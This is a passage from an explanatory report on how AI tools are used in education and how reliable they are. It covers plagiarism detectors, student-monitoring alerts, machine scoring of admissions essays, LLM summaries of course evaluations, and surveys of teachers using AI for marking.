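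The quarter is a share of accusations, including referrals that had nothing to do with AI, so it is not the detector's false-positive rate, which is a share of honest essays. The other three-quarters were not necessarily guilty, since the outcome depended on what students had to do to clear themselves.

One paramedic student asked for more evidence and received a copy of his own assignment, identical to the detection report but without the highlighting, according to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. The university also asked accused students for their search histories, and the prospect of having to repeat a unit made it hard to refuse, the technology site Dataconomy reports. A search history could show that a student had used a chatbot, but one with no trace of chatbot use proves little, because the student could have used another device. The students therefore had to disprove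 an allegation that the university had not supported with independent evidence.

The investigation process did harm before anyone reached a finding. The investigation of Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student, lasted six months. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which could have kept her from getting a graduate job. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, but internal documents show that the university had known of problems for more than a year.

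Under ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters*, a less experienced student will usually receive a finding of poor academic practice, which the university records but does not treat as misconduct. A committee hears the most serious cases, and nobody who referred or investigated a case can sit on the committee that hears it. But if the committee has only a detection report to read, its members are in no better position to judge the case than the people who referred or investigated it.

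A US federal court considered a case with stronger evidence in *Harris v. Adams* (2024). Turnitin had flagged a history project by a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts, but the flag only prompted the teacher to look further. The document's revision history showed about 52 minutes of work, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The project also cited books that don't exist. The student's parents asked the court to order the school to change his grade and remove the discipline from his record. In a preliminary ruling, the judge refused, finding that the school probably had the better case.

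Each kind of evidence has limits. A revision history can show that text arrived in large blocks, but some students draft in another program and paste the result. A conversation about the essay tests whether the student understands it, but a nervous student may do badly. Invented sources are the strongest evidence, because a student who cites a book that doesn't exist has done something wrong regardless of who wrote the sentence.

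A rule that requires evidence beyond a software flag protects students only if the university pays someone to look for that evidence. The University of Melbourne says that Turnitin alone cannot substantiate misconduct, but tutors told its student union, UMSU, that they lacked the resources to investigate properly. One said that tutors are paid for 30 minutes per essay.

### How a safety alert reaches a school

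Thousands of US school districts use software to look for signs that students may harm themselves or others. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, uses algorithms to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for possible signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide, according to Newsday's summary of a joint investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. When the algorithms find one, a company reviewer looks at a screenshot and decides whether to alert the school. If the danger seems imminent, the company phones the school, and if nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. Otherwise, school staff decide what to do.

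The company's reviewer sees the words with little context, while the school knows the student but sees only what the company passes on. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) cites records from Lawrence, Kansas, showing that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

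Some of the mistakes were easy to settle. Gaggle flagged photographs by students in one class for possible nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, but students who had kept copies could show that there was no nudity. Natasha Torkzaban, another Lawrence student, said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

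Figures like these seldom become public, because the companies keep them private and many schools don't track them. In Lawrence, Torkzaban and other students sued the district in 2025, alleging dragnet searches of students without any suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Access to records became a separate dispute, and in July 2026 a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal costs after finding that it had broken the state's open records law in bad faith, according to the Kansas Press Association's *Judge rules Lawrence school district must pay $113K in attorney fees* (2026). The lawsuit over the searches was still going on at the end of September, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026).

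### Whether a false alarm is worth its cost

A missed warning can end in a death, so a school could reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member, Anne Costello, described the monitoring as a "trade for the greater good". In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the district, in one year. A counsellor there said that even a false alarm gave her a chance to meet a student she might not have known, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a copy of the joint investigation.

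Her argument is good when an alert leads to a friendly conversation, but much weaker when the police respond. In August 2023, Gaggle flagged a threatening joke that a 13-year-old in Tennessee made in a chat with classmates who were teasing her. Police arrested her the same morning, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little time to consider the context. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment".

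In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these students may have been in danger. For those who weren't, a false alarm led to an examination that many children remember as traumatic, according to a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center.

Alerts also cause less visible harms. A student who learns that the words "mental health" can trigger an alert may stop writing about the subject, even to people who could help. Alerts also create sensitive records. When the reporters requested documents for their investigation, they were inadvertently sent almost 3,500 that named students or contained other private details, and anyone with the link could have read them.

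The benefits are just as hard to measure. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the EFF, a digital rights group that opposes such monitoring, points out that the company designed the measure itself. To count a life saved, someone has to know what the student would have done without the alert. The Lawrence figures also don't show how many students in danger the software missed. Exam bodies can check a random sample of unflagged scripts, but if a school did the same, staff would be reading the private writing of students nobody had reason to suspect. Serious cases are also so rare that a small sample would probably contain none.

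Accepting false alarms is therefore easiest to justify when a trained person who knows the student responds first and involves the police only if they see a real danger. The case would be stronger still if districts published what happened after each kind of alert.

### One human and one machine reader at Virginia Tech

Virginia Tech asks applicants for four short essays of up to 120 words each. Until 2025, two people scored each essay from 1 to 12, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. For applications from August 2025, Virginia Tech (2025) replaced one of the two people with a language model. Another person now reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make the final decision on every applicant. Grades, course difficulty and the chosen subject count for more than the essays.

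Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describes the model's role as confirming the human reader's score. The GRE similarly uses a scoring engine to check one human marker. The lower threshold makes a further reading more likely for any given gap, and the university presents it as a way to ensure accuracy. But two people used to read every essay, and now only one does unless the scores are far enough apart. The developers trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring guide, so it may share the human readers' biases.

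The university says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness over three years, but its announcement and FAQs give no figures. According to COWC's *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, a copy of a Forbes interview, Juan Espinoza, who runs admissions, said the researchers couldn't show that the system was as effective as a real person until the most recent year. Matching a person is a modest standard if two people often disagree about a 120-word essay.

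Louis Hickman, who leads the research team, also co-wrote *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, published in 2023. Research assistants and admissions officers looked for seven personal qualities in 3,131 application essays, and the researchers trained language models on their ratings. The models reproduced the human ratings across demographic groups. In a national sample of 309,594 applicants, the models' scores added to predictions of who would graduate within six years. The study is useful evidence that such a system can work, but it used different essays and a different scoring task, so it doesn't replace a published test of Virginia Tech's model.

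Most of what Espinoza has said about results concerns time. In January 2026, he said the system had saved about 8,000 hours so far and that applicants would get their decisions about a month earlier than usual, according to Dnes.bg's *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ*, a Bulgarian news report. He had given the same figure for hours before the cycle began, so it may be the original estimate rather than a measurement. The previous year's 57,622 applicants would have written about 230,000 essays. At two minutes per reading, removing one human reading of each essay would save about 7,700 hours. If the model and the reader differed by more than two points on a fifth of the essays, the extra readings would reduce that saving by about 1,500 hours.

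The disagreement rate would be more informative about the system than the hours are, because it would show how often a second person still reads an essay and, if broken down by group, whose essays the model and the readers score differently. *Admissions in the Age of AI* (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026) presented Virginia Tech to other admissions staff as a case study in April 2026, but there seem to be no published figures on how often the scores differed or whose score the extra reader supported.

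Meredith Broussard, who studies AI ethics at New York University, objects that machine scoring rewards predictable writing, the opposite of what colleges should want from students. Virginia Tech's design gives some protection, because another person will read an unusual essay if the human reader scores it high and the model scores it low, but not if both give it a middling score.

Other universities divide the reading between software and staff differently. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill faced complaints after its student newspaper reported that software was assessing the grammar and style of applicants' essays. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, quotes the university's assurance that trained people evaluate every application. The University of California uses only human readers, according to the Los Angeles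 Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). At Caltech, an AI voice interviewed roughly a tenth of recent early applicants about research projects they had submitted, and staff then watched the recordings, so they did not have to rely on a score.

### What a reviewer can establish

Some of these outputs have a right answer that a person can look up. Syracuse University uses AI to convert applicants' grades to a common scale, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. Anyone with the transcript can check the result. School staff in Lawrence could likewise open a flagged file and see that it was homework.

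It is harder to tell whether a student is in danger, and the flagged text is rarely enough to decide. A counsellor can at least ask the student, talk to the family and check again the following week. The counsellor may still be wrong, and if they wrongly conclude that the student is safe, the mistake may be discovered too late.

In a misconduct case, the reviewer has to determine whether the student used AI in a forbidden way, which the essay alone can't establish. Reading it more carefully or running it through a second detector produces only another opinion about its style. The reviewer has to look for drafts, a revision history or false references, and ask the student how they wrote the essay. If none of this supports the flag, the reviewer has no good basis for a finding, however high the detector's percentage.

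A reviewer of an admissions essay has all the relevant text, but only readers' judgement determines whether 120 words about community service deserve a 7 or a 9. Adding readers can make scores more consistent, and a university can check whether scores predict how its own students do later, but it seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Applicants also have weaker grounds for contesting a low score, since they can only argue that another reader might have liked the essay more, while a student accused of misconduct may have a revision history that shows hours of work.

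## Summaries of comments, reports and student records

Anyone checking a summary of 200 student comments has to go back to the comments, which is the work the summary was meant to avoid. The problem is most serious in student evaluations of teaching, the surveys students fill in at the end of a course. Chamberland, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching at Scale* that Texas law requires public universities to run these surveys for undergraduate classroom courses and publish the results, and that universities use them in decisions about promotion and teaching awards.

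Student surveys are a doubtful measure of teaching even before anyone summarises them. Ratings correlate only weakly with how much students learn, and women and lecturers from some ethnic groups tend to get lower ratings however well they teach. A summary of the surveys has the same faults. It can also omit, soften or invent a complaint, attribute it to more students than made it, or mix up who said what.

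### Selecting sentences or writing new ones

Software can summarize comments by selecting sentences that students wrote or by writing new ones, and the method affects which errors are possible. Language models normally write new sentences.

| Error | Selecting original sentences | Writing new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Possible | Possible |
| Invented content | Not possible, though a sentence cut from its comment can mislead | Possible |
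| Softened sentiment | The words survive, but the software may pick the milder ones | Possible |
| Overgeneralisation | Possible if readers take a few sentences as typical | Possible, for example "students felt" for a view that two students held |
| Loss of who said what | Possible once a sentence leaves its comment | Possible, and harder to notice because views merge |

*SETSUM* (2022) describes a system of the first kind, built at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill before current language models existed. It sorts the sentences in students' comments by topic, such as assignments, and then picks five sentences for each topic, one at a time. At each step it adds the sentence with the highest value of

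J = centrality − overlap − imbalance

Centrality measures how similar a sentence is to the others on the same topic. Overlap is the sentence's similarity to the closest sentence already chosen, so the formula discourages repetition. Imbalance is the gap between the average sentiment of the chosen sentences and that of all the sentences on the topic. The developers added this term because the most central sentences tended to be positive. In a test on 100 courses, the formula reduced the gap, though only from 0.41 to 0.34 for comments on courses.

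The formula is likely to leave out a complaint that only one or two students make, however serious, because few other sentences resemble it and its centrality is therefore low. Extraction avoids invented content, which is why the developers chose it, but it does not prevent omissions.

Selected sentences can also mislead. If a student writes "The lectures were excellent. Then in week four he stopped turning up", the first sentence alone gives the wrong impression. SETSUM therefore lets the reader click through to the full comment. All ten professors who tried the first version said it helped them interpret their evaluations more efficiently, but only four thought it helped them do so with less bias.

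About one student in six had written a comment, so even a perfect summary would cover only the small group who chose to write.

### Lost complaints and invented ones at Aalborg

Zhang, Lindsay and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Actionable Course Evaluation Student Feedback to Lecturers*, tested a system that writes new sentences. They used 742 responses from 75 computer science courses at Aalborg University in Denmark. The model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, first summarised all the responses for a course. The researchers then prompted it to turn the summary into advice for the lecturer, leave out names, and keep the advice factual and appropriate. Three people assessed the results.

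They judged most of the output factually correct, but it left out strong words such as "hopeless" and "super helpful", so the feedback read much like feedback on courses students had described more mildly. A lecturer might find this version easier to read, but a head of department deciding whether to step in needs to know whether students found a course slightly unclear or hopeless.

The model also included names several times despite being instructed not to. These mentions were all positive and harmless, but the model could make the same mistake when students accuse someone.

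When students disagreed, the model's feedback often included only one side. In one example, a student liked online teaching and another did not, but the feedback described all students as liking it. When there were very few responses, the feedback included problems that no student had raised. For the seven courses with a single response each, it went beyond what the student had written.

Most of the invented points seem to have come from the second step, when the model's input was its own summary instead of the comments and the instruction required advice whether or not the students had suggested anything. Some of the advice was impossible to follow, such as changing the number of credits for a course. One set of suggestions included seating students closer together during Covid restrictions so that they could see the slides.

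Llama 2 is old and small, and it worked from a mixture of Danish and English. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give no error counts, so their study shows what can go wrong but not how often. A university can still avoid this design weakness by asking the model only for a summary, or by keeping its advice separate from what students wrote.

### Replacing names at Texas A&M

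The College of Engineering at Texas A&M University uses ordinary software to replace instructors' names in student comments before the comments reach the language model, instead of relying on an instruction to keep names out. Chamberland and colleagues, who work there, report that the software allows for misspellings and nicknames and replaces each name with "Jordan Taylor". This protects privacy and prevents a name from influencing the model. They don't mention replacing pronouns, so a comment that calls the lecturer "she" may still reveal her sex. Replacing a name also can't remove a prejudice that shaped what the student wrote.

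In 2023–24 the system processed 141,512 comments from 10,733 course sections using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model Google has since replaced. The system omits small sections with few responses because a summary might not be representative. Leaving them out also avoids the situation in which the Aalborg model invented problems.

The system leaves comments that contain hate speech, personal attacks or harassment out of the summary and sends them to administrators. This spares lecturers from abuse, but software that looks for abusive language could easily confuse a student who insults a lecturer with a student who quotes a lecturer's insult. The comment quoting the lecturer may be the most important one in the file, and it will be missed unless an administrator reads it and recognises the difference.

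Department heads and awards committees use the summaries alongside charts of each lecturer's ratings. The college tells them to treat a summary as a starting point, and they can open the original comments. Yet Chamberland and colleagues also present two advantages of letting an awards committee consult a short summary instead of hundreds of comments: it saves reading, and isolated comments have less influence. The lower influence helps when an isolated comment is spiteful, but it also means the committee may never see a truthful report of misconduct. A European university whose committees read summaries instead of comments would also find it hard to argue that its software merely prepared for the decision.

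The evidence that the summaries are accurate is weak. In early trials they generally covered the same main themes that human readers found, and no lecturer reported a significant inaccuracy, but Chamberland and colleagues give no figures for either check. Summaries that cover the main themes may still miss rare complaints, and a lecturer has no reason to protest when a summary leaves out a criticism. The college was still working on a rule against penalising anyone solely on the basis of AI output.

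Although a dean can't read all 141,512 comments, a committee deciding one person's promotion could read the few hundred that concern that person. The amount of reading per model request is also small, since the system made 5,375 requests that year, or one for about every 26 comments.

### Minority views and broad claims: evidence from outside education

Studies of other kinds of text suggest that some of these errors persist in models newer than Aalborg's. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising the American public's opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most others'. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who thought their view did differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for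 tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

People can be wrong about whether their view is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most of these differed from the opinions people had called unusual themselves, but the average gap was similar, at 0.03 to 0.04. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the gap almost vanished. The models therefore seem to underrepresent minority views, though an average can't show whether every such view lost a little detail or a few disappeared completely. The scores are also approximate, because they came from another model whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48.

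*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar warning, that opinion summaries may suppress minority viewpoints.

Summaries of science often overgeneralise, for example by turning "patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment works". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). Because these are odds, if 20 per cent of the human summaries had contained one, the figure for the models would be about 55 per cent. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all of them date from early 2025 or before.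 Models may well make the same error with student comments, for example by summarising "three students found the pace too fast" as "the pace was too fast".

### Are people's summaries any better?

A person with 200 comments to summarise also leaves things out, and may dwell on one cruel remark. Several studies have found that readers prefer model summaries to human ones and that these contain fewer unsupported statements. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives reasons to doubt these comparisons. A language model used as the judge may favour whichever summary comes first or text that resembles its own. People also add helpful background on purpose, and a count of unsupported statements includes this background along with a model's fabrications.

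Scores for faithfulness, meaning accuracy to the source, can also hide omissions. The scoring rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it leaves out specific details or replaces them with broader terms. If a student wrote that the lecturer gave the exam questions to friends, "Students commented on the exam" could count as faithful. The rule is sensible for detecting invented content, but a university that bought a tool for its high faithfulness score would still know little about what the tool omits.

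Without a model's summary, often nobody above the lecturer would read the comments, so even an imperfect summary is probably useful for finding courses that need attention. In promotion decisions, there are few enough comments for someone to read, so a summary should be compared with that person's reading.

### How seldom anyone tests these tools in use

Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, reviewed 421 studies, published between 2015 and mid-2026, of software that analyses written comments in teaching evaluations. Most of the software did something simpler than summarising. In 300 of the studies, it classified comments as positive or negative.

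| What the study reached | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed output that someone could act on, or went further | 258 | 61% |
| Had intended users evaluate the output, or went further | 49 | 12% |
| Used or piloted the system in a real institution, or went further | 42 | 10% |
| Measured an effect on decisions, teaching or outcomes | 17 | 4% |

Studies of generative models did somewhat better, with eight of 34 reaching at least the second level, but the group is small and mostly recent. Eicher and da Silva also lacked the full text of more than a third of the records they wanted, and recent records were over-represented among these, so the results for current models may change.

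Even fewer studies checked for fairness. Only 34 reported results separately for different groups, and eight used a formal fairness measure. Researchers may have done more checks than they reported, but a university looking for a tested tool can only go by what they published.

Many studies also leave out facts needed to interpret a summary. Only 27 gave enough information to work out what share of students wrote comments. Some researchers merge the answers to different questions, which can destroy their meaning. "The labs" is praise in answer to "What went well?" but a complaint in answer to "What should change?" Merging can also make one student who answered both questions look like two.

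### Four comments in 200

In this invented example, 200 students each write one comment on a course. Four report, in different words, that the lecturer gave the exam questions in advance to students working on his research project. The university asks a model for the five most common themes. Clear slides, slow feedback, heavy workload, helpful tutors and a cold lecture hall each appear in at least 15 comments, so the list omits the four reports about the exam.

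A careful administrator checks the summary by reading 20 comments at random. The chance that all four reports fall outside the sample is

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × (178 ÷ 198) × (177 ÷ 197) ≈ 0.65

The first fraction is the chance that one of the reports is among the 180 unread comments, the second is the chance that another is too, given that the first is unread, and so on. The administrator has only about a 35 per cent chance of seeing at least one report. The chance of seeing two or more is much lower, and a single report might look like a grudge.

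| Comments read at random | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 5% |
| 50 | 69% | 26% |
| 100 | 94% | 69% |

A small random check is therefore a poor way to find something rare.

A targeted search works better, provided someone decides beforehand what to look for. Searching for a word is crude, since "leaked" might find one of the four comments while "exam" would bring up dozens of harmless ones. The university could instead have a model read each comment separately and flag any that might allege cheating, harassment, discrimination or danger. If the model recognises 80 per cent of such comments and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, a person has about 13 comments to read. Assuming the model's misses are independent, there is about a 97 per cent chance that these include at least two of the four reports. The misses might not be independent,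 however, because if all four students hint at the problem instead of stating it, the model could miss every one.

Links from each claim in the summary to the comments behind it also help readers check the claim. A reader who clicks on "students found feedback slow" can see whether 50 students wrote this or three, how angry they were, and whether anyone disagreed. An invented claim would have no comment to support it, but a model can link a claim to a real comment that doesn't support it, so somebody has to read the linked comments.

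The software can help expose omissions by listing every comment that no claim links to. If the five themes account for 160 of the 200 comments, a person who reads the remaining 40 may find all four reports. The links should point to sentences instead of whole comments. Otherwise "Great slides, but his project students already had the exam questions" would count as covered if a claim mentioned only the slides.

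*OmitEHR* automates a search of this kind, though for hospital records. A model trained on 5,000 admissions predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the software takes the 100 sentences rated most likely to be included, has a language model check whether the summary covers each one, and lists any that are missing. Two doctors reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model to judge importance. The check cost 3 to 13 US cents per summary.

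A university might copy the method, but it would need thousands of good human summaries to train the model, and the model would learn the writers' habits. If past reports on teaching rarely mentioned allegations against lecturers, the model would learn to leave them out. A human-written list of serious matters avoids this problem.

The university could also have someone read everything. At 20 seconds a comment, 200 comments take a little over an hour.

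### Sorting comments into themes

Besides a summary, researchers and administrators often want counts, such as how many students complained about workload. This requires sorting each comment into one or more themes, which researchers call coding. A language model can do this quickly, and the usual test is whether it agrees with expert coders.

Chamberland and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fuller and others in which ChatGPT found much the same themes in course evaluations as the instructors did, along with some subthemes too narrow to be useful. The instructors averaged 27.5 minutes per set of comments, while ChatGPT took seconds. But matching the list of themes is an easier standard to meet than sorting each comment correctly. A model can list the right themes and still put many comments under the wrong ones, which would make the counts wrong.

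SETSUM's developers tested the sorting itself. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the software's labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The original method scored about 0.49, and a later one that learned from labelled examples reached 0.63 to 0.65. The professors who tried the system also noticed that some sentences were under the wrong topic. Current models may do better, but the correct labels are uncertain too. Two of the developers labelled the test sentences together, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed. Only 54 of the studies that Eicher and da Silva reviewed reported how well human coders agreed.

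Overall agreement is especially misleading for rare themes. In the exam questions example, software that never used the label "exam misconduct" would be right about 196 of the 200 comments, or 98 per cent. Software that found three of the four reports and wrongly flagged six other comments would be right about only 96.5 per cent, with an F1 score of 0.46. The second program is far more useful, because a person could read its nine flagged comments in a few minutes.

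Eicher and da Silva's own review shows the difficulty. They used language models to code the 421 studies, and one of the rarer categories was whether a study discussed the risks of using its output in decisions about lecturers, such as promotion or sanctions. The models put 18 studies in this category, and da Silva confirmed nine when he checked them. The published counts suggest that he found three more among 66 studies the models had left out. The two sets of labels would then agree on 72 of 84 studies, or 86 per cent, even though he confirmed only half of the models' positive labels. Eicher and da Silva kept 18 as the official figure while a further check was under way.

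Someone also has to choose the themes. SETSUM's developers drew up 15 themes for courses and 11 for instructors after reading 100 random comments on each. A problem that appears in one comment in 200 would be missing from such a sample about 60 per cent of the time. Software limited to the resulting list would then have to put the problem under another theme or leave it out.

At Texas A&M, the themes come from six survey questions that a college committee selected, covering matters such as course organisation, feedback and teaching methods. Lecturers had a say through the university's governance, which is a good reason for them to accept the list. But a report that someone leaked an exam doesn't obviously belong under any of the six. A university can reduce this problem by adding a category for serious allegations and another for comments that fit nowhere, and by having a person read both.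 A model that proposes the themes may find some that the committee overlooked, but if it groups comments by how common they are, it will still miss the rare ones.

### Special-needs plans

How often something appears in a student's file is an even worse guide to its importance. In England, a child with substantial special needs may have an education, health and care plan. The local authority writes the plan using advice from the parents, the school, an educational psychologist and others, and must then arrange the special educational provision it sets out. In the United States, an individualized education program serves a similar purpose and must include measurable goals and the frequency and duration of services.

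A language model could summarise the reports behind such a plan or draft the plan itself, and small changes in wording would have large effects. If a therapist recommends 30 minutes of speech therapy twice a week and the draft promises "regular access to speech therapy", the draft is faithful by the scoring rules described above, but the family has lost the number it would need to show that the school isn't providing enough. A single mention of a seizure or self-harm may also matter more than ten pages about the student's reading.

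It also matters who said what. A teacher may report that a child is calm all day, while a parent reports that the child breaks down at home. Both can be true, and together they may suggest that the child is hiding distress at school. A summary that kept only the teacher's account, as the Aalborg model kept one side of a disagreement, would remove the reason for further assessment. If a summary merged the two accounts into "some anxiety", readers couldn't tell whom to ask about it.

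Error rates from hospital summaries may not apply to special-needs plans. A local authority could measure its own rates by having specialists compare a set of drafts with the original reports and count lost quantities and missing needs separately from invented ones.

It should also test for bias. As in the Stanford experiment on essay feedback, it could change only the child's name, sex or ethnicity in a file and compare the needs and amounts of support in the resulting drafts. It would have to run each version several times to allow for chance variation. Replacing the name with a placeholder would not be enough, because these files describe the child's home, language and family throughout.

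Parents in England can comment on a draft plan, and in the United States they belong to the team that writes the program. They know the child and may notice a missing diagnosis at once. They are less likely to notice that "twice a week" has become "regular", so the therapist who made the recommendation should check that part of the draft against the original report.

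## What surveys, usage records and pilots show about everyday practice

Texas publishes figures on how many essays its scoring engine passes to human markers, but nobody publishes such figures for teachers who paste a class's essays into a chatbot at home. The evidence on everyday marking comes from surveys, an AI company's usage records and small trials. They suggest that teachers use language models much less for marking than for planning lessons, but they provide little evidence of how carefully teachers check the marks.

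### How many teachers use AI to mark

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 545 US schoolteachers for the broadcaster NPR in April and May 2026. In the *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62 per cent said they had used AI to help with their work. Of those, 69 per cent had used it to create quizzes, study guides or other materials, but only 15 per cent (about 9 per cent of all the teachers surveyed) had used it for "grading or providing written feedback on student work".

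Other surveys give figures from 4 to 45 per cent, probably in large part because their wording differs. The table compares Ipsos with five of them. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* covers teachers in England, and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) covers those in the United States. Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports a YouGov poll for Bett, an education technology exhibition. Education Week (2025) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, and THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports one by TPT, a marketplace for school materials.

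| Source | Who answered | Use they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 339 US teachers who had used AI, 2026 | Grading or written feedback | 15% |
| Government Technology | AI users among 1,033 UK teachers | Marking or grading pupils' work | 8% |
| Department for Education | 400 primary teachers in England who had used AI, December 2025 | Assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback | 8% |
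| Department for Education | 389 secondary teachers in England who had used AI, December 2025 | Assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback | 34% |
| Gallup | US teachers, 2025 | Grading, at least once a month | 16% |
| Education Week | US teachers, 2024–25 | "Grading tools" | 45% |
| THE Journal | 11,500 educators worldwide, 2026 | Grading | 4% |

The 45 per cent figure is hard to compare with the others because "grading tools" could include software that scores multiple-choice quizzes. The sample also differs. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, all 806 teachers taught grades 6 to 12, where students probably write more.

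The English figure for secondary teachers probably also overstates the use of models for marking, since a teacher who used a model only to write a test could have ticked the same box. Still, the gap between primary and secondary teachers is plausible. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool* similarly found that middle and high school teachers concentrated their use of one popular product on materials, feedback and assessment.

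None of these options separates a comment on a practice draft from a mark that counts towards a final grade. A teacher who once asked a chatbot to comment on a paragraph could give Ipsos the same answer as a teacher who uses one to set every end-of-term grade. The surveys therefore can't show how many high-stakes marks come from a language model.

One large English survey appears to contradict the others, but the figure responsible may be a misprint. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports answers from between 8,000 and 10,000 teachers to questions on Teacher Tapp, a daily polling app, in November and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for schoolwork, it gives 46 per cent for marking. But this figure appears between 39 and 11 per cent in a list otherwise ordered from highest to lowest, and the article concludes that most use is not in marking. The figure is therefore weak evidence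 that nearly half of AI-using teachers use it for marking.

The share of US teachers who used AI at all rose from 32 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025, according to Langreo's *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (2026). Its use for marking may not have grown at the same rate. In one US district described in the American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), 94 per cent of educators use AI, but grading, feedback and the analysis of student work are among the less common uses.

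Teachers may also under-report their use of AI. Some may not want to admit to a pollster that they handed their marking over to it, and others may not know that they use it. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 24 per cent of teachers said their educational tools had added AI automatically.

AI can also influence marks through detection software, which a question about chatbots would miss. Of the 291 teachers in the Ipsos survey who had tried such software, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether work was a student's own, and 26 per cent did so when grading. That 26 per cent is about 15 per cent of all the teachers surveyed, which may be more than the 9 per cent who use AI to grade or comment. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the same paper received 13 to 20 fewer marks out of 100 when it had a high detection score.

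### What Claude's records show about university staff

Those surveys mostly cover schools. For universities, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025. It began with free and paid individual accounts linked to higher-education email addresses. Software then selected conversations about tasks specific to educators, such as writing a syllabus or grading an assignment, and matched each to a task in the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. Only about 1.5 per cent of the conversations from these addresses passed the filter.

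Of the education-related Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed, 57 per cent were about developing courses and 7 per cent, or roughly 5,200, were about assessing students. Anthropic classed 48.9 per cent of grading-related conversations as automation-heavy, meaning the user mostly had Claude do the task instead of working on it with Claude. Only conversations about managing finances and fundraising had a higher share. Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its product, called the grading figure concerning.

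The 48.9 per cent figure may cover more than marking. Anthropic calls the category "maintaining student records and evaluating academic performance", so it could include routine record-keeping, which people may be happier to hand over. It could also include conversations with students, since they have university email addresses too, and a student's request to grade a draft against the rubric could look much like a lecturer's.

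The 7 per cent is a share of conversations, not of lecturers who use Claude to mark. A lecturer who opens a new conversation for each of 100 essays counts 100 times, while one who pastes them all into a single conversation counts once. The data also come from May and June, which are exam season at many universities, so the share might be lower in October.

Even a perfect classification of the conversations would not show what happened to the marks. Suppose a lecturer pastes in an essay and a rubric, receives a mark of 62 with reasons, and ends the conversation. The lecturer may have already read the essay, settled on 64 and wanted only a second opinion, or may have entered 62 in the gradebook without reading the essay. The record would be the same in both cases. A long exchange doesn't prove that the lecturer checked the mark either, because the lecturer could spend it asking for a friendlier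 tone. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how far Claude's responses affected final grades.

Anthropic also surveyed 22 staff at Northeastern University in the United States who had taken up AI early. They thought AI was least effective at grading. One had tried using a model to grade papers and found the results "simply not good enough". A survey of so few early adopters at one university can't show what lecturers in general think, and the respondents may not be the people whose conversations Anthropic classed as automation-heavy.

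### Where checking used up the time saved

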